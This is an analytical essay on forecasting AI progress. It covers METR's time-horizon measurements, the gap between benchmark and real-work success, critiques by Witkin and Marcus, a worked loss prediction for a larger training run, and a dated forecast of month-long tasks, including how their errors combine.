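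Naam's figure also includes an adjustment that the rough check leaves out. He raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for failures that the agent didn't cause, where the request was ambiguous or impossible or a tool failed. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment hardly affects his conclusions.

The rough curve supports him on this point. If a tenth of the requests were impossible, the agents would have completed 51% and 39% of the possible ones, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. The impossible share can't be much more than half, because agents completed 46% of the shorter tasks. If it were half, the horizon would be about 4.5 hours, still half the 9 hours estimated from the capability score.

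A difference in whose time is measured could explain much more of the gaps. METR's times come from skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and a newcomer 160. Its horizon is 16 minutes in expert time and 160 minutes in newcomer time. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are for experts and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold.

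The remaining gap is between two different kinds of success. METR's scorer checks whether the result passes fixed tests, while OpenAI's classifier judges whether an agent did what a researcher wanted. The people who use the agents also choose the tasks. OpenAI's rates average over whichever agents those people used, whereas a capability score describes one system. Naam's comparison is good evidence against treating METR's hours as hours of an employee's ordinary work. But it doesn't show that AI systems are 33 times worse at real work than on tests, because an unknown part of that factor comes from measuring human time differently.

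### Tasks that need judgment

Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve their systems at coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. It's much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, because it may take months to tell whether the choice was good. If developers keep training mostly on work that software can check, test scores could rise faster than performance on other work, and a correction based on today's gap would be too small next year.

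For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that need judgment. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations and METR's staff rated them. Newsroom America reports that the staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, but the researchers described newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design could meet the bar without being useful to METR. In another task, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

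A count of zero is also weak evidence about the true success rate. If the true rate were 26%, staff who rated ten designs would still find none useful about 5% of the time. With 50 designs, a true rate of 6% would give the same chance. Counting only useful designs would also hide the year's improvement, just as exact-match scoring hides progress on long answers, so a forecaster needs ratings with several levels. METR's Matt Putz nevertheless expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

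OpenAI's researchers describe a similar limit, though their accounts suggest it has eased somewhat. According to Infobae, those who worked on pretraining credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said that Codex had identified key insights, and another that his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. These are recollections from people who use Codex daily, and nobody has tried to reproduce the ideas without it.

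### Other fields and finished products

Results from other fields can indicate whether software is typical. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Cheng applied METR's method to benchmarks in several fields. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were tens of times shorter than those for software and mathematics, but most grew at broadly similar rates. A forecaster using software results could therefore predict roughly how quickly AI systems will improve in a new field while badly misjudging what they can do there today. The comparison leaves out work that is hard to test, because it covers only fields with benchmarks.

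Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that on economically relevant tasks, the time a person needs only weakly predicts whether an AI system succeeds. This makes any time horizon unstable. If a system's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to 60%, its 50% horizon doubles when the curve of success against task length has a steepness of 0.6, but grows 57-fold when the curve is flatter, with a steepness of 0.1. A company that wants to use AI for such tasks would do better to forecast the success rate directly for each kind of task.

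Even reliable success on individual tasks may not lead to many more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. This gap could arise if, for example, coding accounts for 36% of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total time would then fall to 77% of what it was, allowing 30% more releases. Coding activity isn't the same as coding speed, so the 36% is only an illustration.

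In its September post, OpenAI expects that as agents take over some AI research tasks, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' effort and limit the pace. Predicting research progress therefore requires measuring it directly, and counts of experiments or lines of code are poor substitutes.

### Witkin's and Marcus's objections

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's time horizons show almost nothing about whether AI will replace many workers. His evidence on realism comes from METR itself. Kwa and colleagues listed five ways their tasks differ from real ones: software can score them, they don't involve other agents, they rarely require careful use of limited resources, they rarely punish a single mistake, and their environments change only when the AI system changes them. They also rated tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors. No system in the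 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the main result.

The 30% score on messier tasks deserves more attention than it got, but it describes old systems, and the gap between messy and tidy tasks is more useful for a forecast than the low score alone. If messier tasks also take people longer, part of the low score is due to length, which METR's curve already includes. A fair test of messiness would compare messy and tidy tasks that take people the same time.

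Witkin's second objection is contamination. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from its main collection of software tasks. Of these, eleven have public solutions and another ten have public task descriptions. METR's later check partly supports him. Leaving out the public tasks greatly lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon but hardly changed most other models' horizons.

Witkin also objects to METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people. For 97 tasks, METR had 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by engineers it recruited mainly through its staff's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which Witkin says rewarded slow work. But it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, including one for beating everyone else on the task, so the net effect on their speed isn't clear. If all the times were off by the same factor, the doubling time would still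 be correct, so such an error matters more to an employer comparing the hours with a job than to a forecaster who needs only the growth rate.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% threshold because succeeding half the time isn't reliable performance. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success, but only about 5 minutes at 95% and 20 seconds at 99%. The last two figures are very uncertain because they depend on a few failures on trivial tasks, but the 12-hour figure still doesn't mean the system can be trusted with 12-hour tasks.

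Whether an employer needs an agent that succeeds 95% of the time depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time. Trying the agent first saves 83 minutes of work on average, so it is worthwhile if instructing the agent and checking the result take less time than that. If the agent has to complete ten such tasks in a row without a check, it will succeed about once in 2,400 attempts, assuming the tasks are independent. At 95% per task, it would succeed 60% of the time.

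This may be why OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail so often. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll was small and the choice was hypothetical, but the result suggests that an agent can be valuable even if its autonomous success rate is low.

Marcus also points out that METR's tasks are limited to software and that a doubling trend need not continue. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview would probably complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. This objection is useful because a test on actual jobs can prove it wrong.

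METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) said that AI systems couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that it was "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact". Marcus was therefore unfair to the blog post in *The latest AI scaling graph*, where he praised METR's technical paper but complained that its blog and tweets left out the careful qualifications.

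Kwa and colleagues at METR argue that their conclusion about the trend would hold even if the measured horizons were off by a factor of ten. If the true horizons were a tenth as long and doubled every seven months, each horizon length would be reached about 23 months, or 3.3 doublings, later than forecast. The argument works only if the factor of ten stays constant over time.

### Measuring the gap and how it changes

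A constant gap is easy to correct for. If the horizon at work is always $1/G$ of the horizon on tests, and both double every $T$ months, the horizon at work lags by $T \log_2 G$ months. With a doubling time of four months, Naam's factor of 33 means a lag of about 20 months. But if the horizon at work doubles only every eight months, the gap keeps growing, and the horizon at work takes about 40 months to reach today's test horizon.

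Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend. The table shows how sensitive this conclusion is. It applies the same rough method as before to the published rates for March and October, first letting the steepness of the curve differ between the two months and then keeping it the same.

| Curve | Horizon | March | October | Growth |
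|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness can change | 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Steepness can change | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| Steepness stays the same | 50% | 37 minutes | 150 minutes | 4.1 times |
| Steepness stays the same | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 4.1 times |

A test horizon that doubles every four months would grow 3.4 times in the same seven months. The 80% gap therefore grows 2.6-fold on the first curve and shrinks slightly on the second, although both curves use the same four success rates. On METR's own tasks, a shared steepness predicted held-out results better. That favours the second curve a little, but nobody has shown that the same is true at OpenAI. OpenAI's charts cover more task lengths and more months than these four rates, so Naam has better evidence than this calculation uses. Results on short tasks with success rates near 80%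 would settle the question best, because the 80% horizon could be estimated from them without extrapolation. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a change.

A company can measure its own gap without estimating horizons. The company in the earlier example wanted to predict, to within 10 points, the share of its data-analysis requests that an AI system could complete. It should draw requests at random, including vague ones, and have the people who would use the results judge the work without knowing whether an AI system or an analyst did it. About 100 requests would give a 95% interval of 10 points either way.

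The next step is to compare the results with the forecast from the benchmark, and to repeat the comparison with later systems. In this invented example, log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate.

| System | Forecast from benchmark | Success on real requests | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Second | 75% | 55% | 20 | 0.90 |
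| Third | 85% | 62% | 23 | 1.25 |

The gap barely changes in points but grows by half in log-odds. The company should choose the scale beforehand, based on the decision it has to make. Points suit estimating how many requests analysts would still have to handle, while log-odds suit a forecast that extends an S-curve.

Detecting a change takes more data than measuring a gap once. With 100 separate requests per system, the growth of 0.43 in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.29, so chance could easily explain it. With 400 per system, the standard error falls to about 0.15, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Running all three systems on the same requests would usually take fewer requests and keep a change in the mix of requests from looking like a change in the systems. The company should also add recent requests each time and run an older system on them to check whether the work has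 become harder.

Some work has a better outcome measure than pass or fail. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, to compare how much progress people and AI systems make per dollar. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI systems up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% in speed and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

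METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement, and estimated it at between $0 and $3,300 for the six systems. The human cost is very uncertain because METR had to reconstruct it from two interviews and an AI system's estimates, and contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. But the test measures an outcome that the contestants themselves want, and an evaluator could repeat it from the same record with each new system.

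## Two predictions checked from start to finish

A developer with a loss curve and a forecaster with METR's trend can follow the same procedure: write the claim down, test it on held-out cases, give an interval and set limits on its use. In the examples below, the developer gets a prediction accurate enough to plan one training run. The forecaster gets a range of dates from 2027 to 2033 and learns which measurements would narrow it.

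### The loss of a run five times larger

The developer has trained systems with up to 10 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, using up to $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The planned run uses five times as much compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train 22.4 billion parameters on 447 billion tokens. The written claim has the usual six parts, and its tolerance is invented.

- Outcome: average loss per token on 10,000 fixed, unseen documents at the end of training.
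- Range: up to $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, at 20 tokens per parameter.
- Population: the developer's own systems.
- Conditions held fixed: text mixture, tokenizer, network design, tuning method and learning-rate schedule, with no repeated text.
- Tolerated error: 0.01, with a larger miss acceptable one time in ten.
- Decision: whether to pay for the run.

With the Besiroglu constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.053, compared with 2.131 for the largest run so far. A loss 0.01 above the prediction would be equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the planned compute, the most this developer can accept.

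The developer should test the formula on fivefold extrapolations, because the planned run is a fivefold extrapolation too. It holds out its largest run, fits the formula to runs with at most a fifth as much compute, and predicts the held-out loss. It then repeats the test with both compute levels divided by five, predicting three smaller runs, and divides them by five again to predict five more. This gives nine prediction errors. The nine runs use 36% as much compute as the planned one, but they require no extra compute if the developer needs them for the final fit anyway.

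Nine errors are just enough for a 90% conformal interval, which extends above and below the prediction by the largest of the nine. If that error is 0.45%, the interval runs from 2.043 to 2.062, just inside the tolerance. If it were 1%, the developer would have to train another run closer to the planned size or find a way to accept a larger miss. An error of 0.45% is plausible but far from guaranteed, since the particle-physics forecast at five times the fitted compute missed by 0.66%.

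Only one of the nine errors comes from the top of the range, so if the errors grow with size, the interval is probably too narrow for the planned run.

The developer should also write down what would void the claim, meaning that the result wouldn't count for or against the formula. The claim is void if the developer changes the text mixture, runs out of fresh text, stops before the learning rate has finished falling, or switches to a new tokenizer. OpenAI recently published the pretraining losses of its systems over several years, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

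Instability during training isn't on the list, so an unstable run counts as a failed prediction.

### The date of a month-long task

The second claim is that AI systems will be able to do a month of skilled work, or 167 hours, by a certain date. The claim needs to define that work more exactly. METR counts only coherent tasks that people can't easily split up, so a set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still counts as a one-hour task. Many employees spend a month on dozens of short tasks, and an AI system could do all of those without being able to complete a single 167-hour task.

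If $H$ is the starting horizon in hours and $T$ is the doubling time, the wait is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{167\,G}{H}$$

where $G$ is the number of times longer the horizon is on tests than at work. For a forecast about test tasks, $G = 1$.

The table starts from METR's May 2026 estimate that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours. At 80% success, the same system's horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates that horizons at that success rate double every 4.2 months. The last row divides the 80% horizon by 33, Naam's estimate of the gap between tests and work inside OpenAI.

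| Claim | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Months from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on test tasks | 16 hours | 3.4 | 89 days | 10 | March 2027 |
| 50% success on test tasks | 16 hours | 3.4 | 131 days | 15 | August 2027 |
| 50% success on test tasks | 16 hours | 3.4 | 197 days | 22 | March 2028 |
| 80% success on test tasks | 3 hours 6 minutes | 5.75 | 4.2 months | 24 | May 2028 |
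| 80% success on real work | 5.6 minutes | 10.8 | 4.2 months | 45 | February 2030 |

The adjustment for real work adds 5 doublings, or 21 months, if the gap stays constant. The forecaster can check the last row by starting from Naam's figure for OpenAI agents in October 2026, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 9.3 doublings, or 39 months, which gives January 2030, in agreement with the row. This checks only the arithmetic, because the factor of 33 comes from the same 16 minutes.

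The 16-hour starting value is only a lower bound. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The press figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, or 40 hours, which allows a rough recalculation. If it refers to 50% success, 2.1 more doublings are needed. At the three rates, these would take 6, 9 or 13 months from Astra's release in September 2026, ending in March, June or October 2027. The earliest date doesn't change, but the latest is now five months earlier. The forecaster shouldn't calculate a growth rate from 16 and 40 hours, because they don't come from the same suite.

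### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the real-work forecast.

| Change | Effect on the February 2030 date | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon is twice or half as long | 4 months earlier or later | METR's reasonable curves for Claude Opus 4.6 differed by about a factor of 2 at 80% |
| Doubling time is 89 days | 14 months earlier | Close to the rate between February 2025 and February 2026 |
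| Doubling time is 197 days | 2 years later | Too slow in the 2025 backtest |
| Gap is 3.3 instead of 33 | 14 months earlier | Possible if most of the gap comes from timing newcomers instead of experts |
| Horizon at work doubles every 8.4 months | 45 months later | OpenAI's published success rates can support either a growing or a stable gap |

The most important assumption, and the one with the least evidence, is that the gap between tests and work stays constant. If the horizon at work grows half as fast as the horizon on tests, the date moves to late 2033. The starting horizon has received much more attention but matters less here. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours, which would make the date only six weeks earlier.

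Forecasters have tested the doubling time more directly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she published on 14 January. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for faster growth and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra already considered her forecast much too conservative. If the 40-hour figure for Astra is right, the best system had reached her 80th percentile by the autumn.

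Written forecasts like this are useful because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has few resolved forecasts to calibrate against. Cotra's forecast and the 2025 backtest both underestimated the pace of progress, but they aren't independent results, because the same change in training methods may have caused both misses and both periods include Claude Opus 4.6.

The doubling time could also become much shorter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the 1.9-fold speed-up discussed earlier, warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If all developers sped up that much, the horizon's doubling time would fall from 4.2 months to 2.2, and the real-work date would be May 2028. Epoch's public data up to September don't show such a speed-up across the frontier.

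### How the errors combine

A one-month error in the doubling time recurs at every doubling, so over 10.8 doublings it moves the date by 10.8 months. An error in the starting horizon enters only once, so a starting value that is too high by a factor of two makes the forecast one doubling, or 4.2 months, too early.

Suppose the standard errors are one month for the doubling time, one doubling for the starting horizon and 1.5 doublings for the gap. These are invented but not extreme. They move the date by 10.8, 4.2 and 6.3 months. If the errors are independent, some will probably offset others, and the combined standard error is

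$$\sqrt{10.8^2 + 4.2^2 + 6.3^2} \approx 13 \text{ months}$$

Measuring the starting horizon perfectly would reduce this only to 12.5 months. Halving the error in the doubling time would reduce it to 9.3.

Errors with a common cause don't offset each other in this way. If developers concentrate on work that software can check, test horizons may grow unusually fast while the gap between tests and work widens. The forecaster would then use too short a doubling time and too small a gap, and both mistakes make the date too early. If those two errors always moved together, the combined standard error would be

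$$\sqrt{(10.8 + 6.3)^2 + 4.2^2} \approx 18 \text{ months}$$

Errors with a common cause can also cancel. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, the starting horizon is twice too high, but so is the ratio of METR's hours to hours at work, and dividing the first by the second removes the error. The forecaster therefore has to work out the direction of each effect before combining them.

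More data reduces only the independent part of an error. The factor-of-four spread in METR's expert estimates corresponds to a standard error of about 1.6 doublings per task. If those errors are independent, averaging over the 26 long tasks without measured times reduces the error to about 0.3 doublings. But if experts overestimate every long project by a factor of two, the average will be one doubling too high, even with 1,000 tasks. Timing people on a few of those projects would help more than adding hundreds of estimates.

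A simulation can combine the errors. For their forecast of a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues made 10,000 random changes to the data for each source of error and looked at how the forecast date varied. A simulation includes only the errors its designer thought of, and if it draws them independently, it misses the effect of a common cause.

### When a missed capability costs more

A forecaster who reports the median date treats a month too early and a month too late as equally bad. A government preparing safeguards may not. Suppose every month without safeguards after the capability arrives costs $c_m$, and every month of safeguards before they are needed costs $c_f$. Delaying the safeguards by a month costs $c_m$ if the capability has already arrived and saves $c_f$ if it hasn't. The two balance when the probability that it has arrived is

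$$P = \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

The table applies this to the real-work forecast, treating the date as a bell curve with a standard error of 13 months.

| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | Chance that the capability has arrived | Date to have safeguards ready |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | February 2030 |
| 3 times | 25% | May 2029 |
| 9 times | 10% | September 2028 |
| 99 times | 1% | July 2027 |

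At a ratio of nine, a government that can tolerate being 18 months early can tolerate being only two months late. The size of the error also matters more. Raising the standard error from 13 to 18 months doesn't change the median, but it moves the 10% date from September 2028 back to March 2028. Someone who ignores common causes will therefore be late most often in the cases where being late does the most harm. The 1% date is much less reliable than the others, because it depends on the far end of a bell curve that nobody has checked.

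The consequences of a mistake depend on the action. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying safety measures to what AI systems can do, while changes to workforce policy can wait for observed effects on jobs. A company deciding whether to hire analysts can often reverse a mistake within a year, so it has less reason to act on a 10% chance than a government protecting power stations from cyberattacks.

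For the loss prediction, it makes little difference if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If funding a disappointing run is three times as bad as passing up a good one, the developer should plan on the 75th percentile of its prediction. The interval is so narrow that this means planning on a loss of 2.056 instead of 2.053.

### Scope statements and withdrawal

A scope statement tells other people how they can use a prediction after its author has moved on.

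| | Loss of the fivefold run | Date of a month-long task |
|---|---|---|
| Supported uses | Deciding whether to pay for the run, and noticing when something has gone wrong in training | Choosing when to review plans, and preparing longer tests before systems need them |
| Unsupported uses | Predicting exam scores or time horizons, comparing developers, or planning a hundredfold jump | Setting a date for replacing staff, or predicting superintelligence |
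| Next check | Loss on the fixed documents when training ends | Test and work horizons in autumn 2027, measured as they were in 2026 |
| Result that withdraws the model | One miss above 0.02, or two in a row above 0.01 in the same direction | Less than one doubling on tests in a year, or a work horizon below 70 minutes in October 2027 |

OpenAI's published losses show why the developer shouldn't use a loss prediction to forecast a time horizon. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses, and nearly all the progress between them came from later training. Lee puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's horizon was therefore about 6 hours, or about 90 times GPT-4's, despite the similar losses.

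The date forecast can't support a staffing decision either, even if it proves accurate. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system with a 167-hour horizon could similarly be dependable on some month-long projects and useless on others, and an employer would need to know which. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so a factor of 33 from AI research may be badly wrong for accounting or law.

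This forecast doesn't contain the evidence needed to support claims about superintelligence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". A forecaster would have to show how much systems that can do a 167-hour task speed up research, and whether the speed-up continues, to reach that conclusion. Cotra also calls for much more and much better evidence.

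The withdrawal rule for the loss formula allows for bad luck. If one run in ten misses by more than 0.01, and misses are equally likely to be high or low, two misses in a row on the same side would happen by chance in about one of every 200 pairs of runs. After withdrawing the formula for fivefold jumps, the developer could still use it for twofold jumps if it passed a held-out test on jumps of that size.

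For the date forecast, the slowest of METR's three doubling times implies almost two doublings a year on test tasks. Less than one doubling a year would be strong evidence against all three rates. The 70-minute limit for real work is midway, on a logarithmic scale, between two possible results. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the work horizon should reach about 116 minutes a year later if its gap with the test horizon stays constant, but only about 43 minutes if the work horizon grows at half the test horizon's rate. If the result is 43 minutes, the forecaster would withdraw the February 2030 date and could start again with the slower rate.

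Some results would show that a forecast was too slow and should be withdrawn. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters revise long timelines when AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either development in 2027 would be a reason to rebuild the forecast immediately instead of waiting for the autumn check.

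Both checks depend on measuring the same way in 2027 as in 2026, which is hard. OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 AI systems it had already measured, partly because some were no longer available. The forecaster should include at least one system whose parameters anyone can download, so evaluators can still run it on the next suite.
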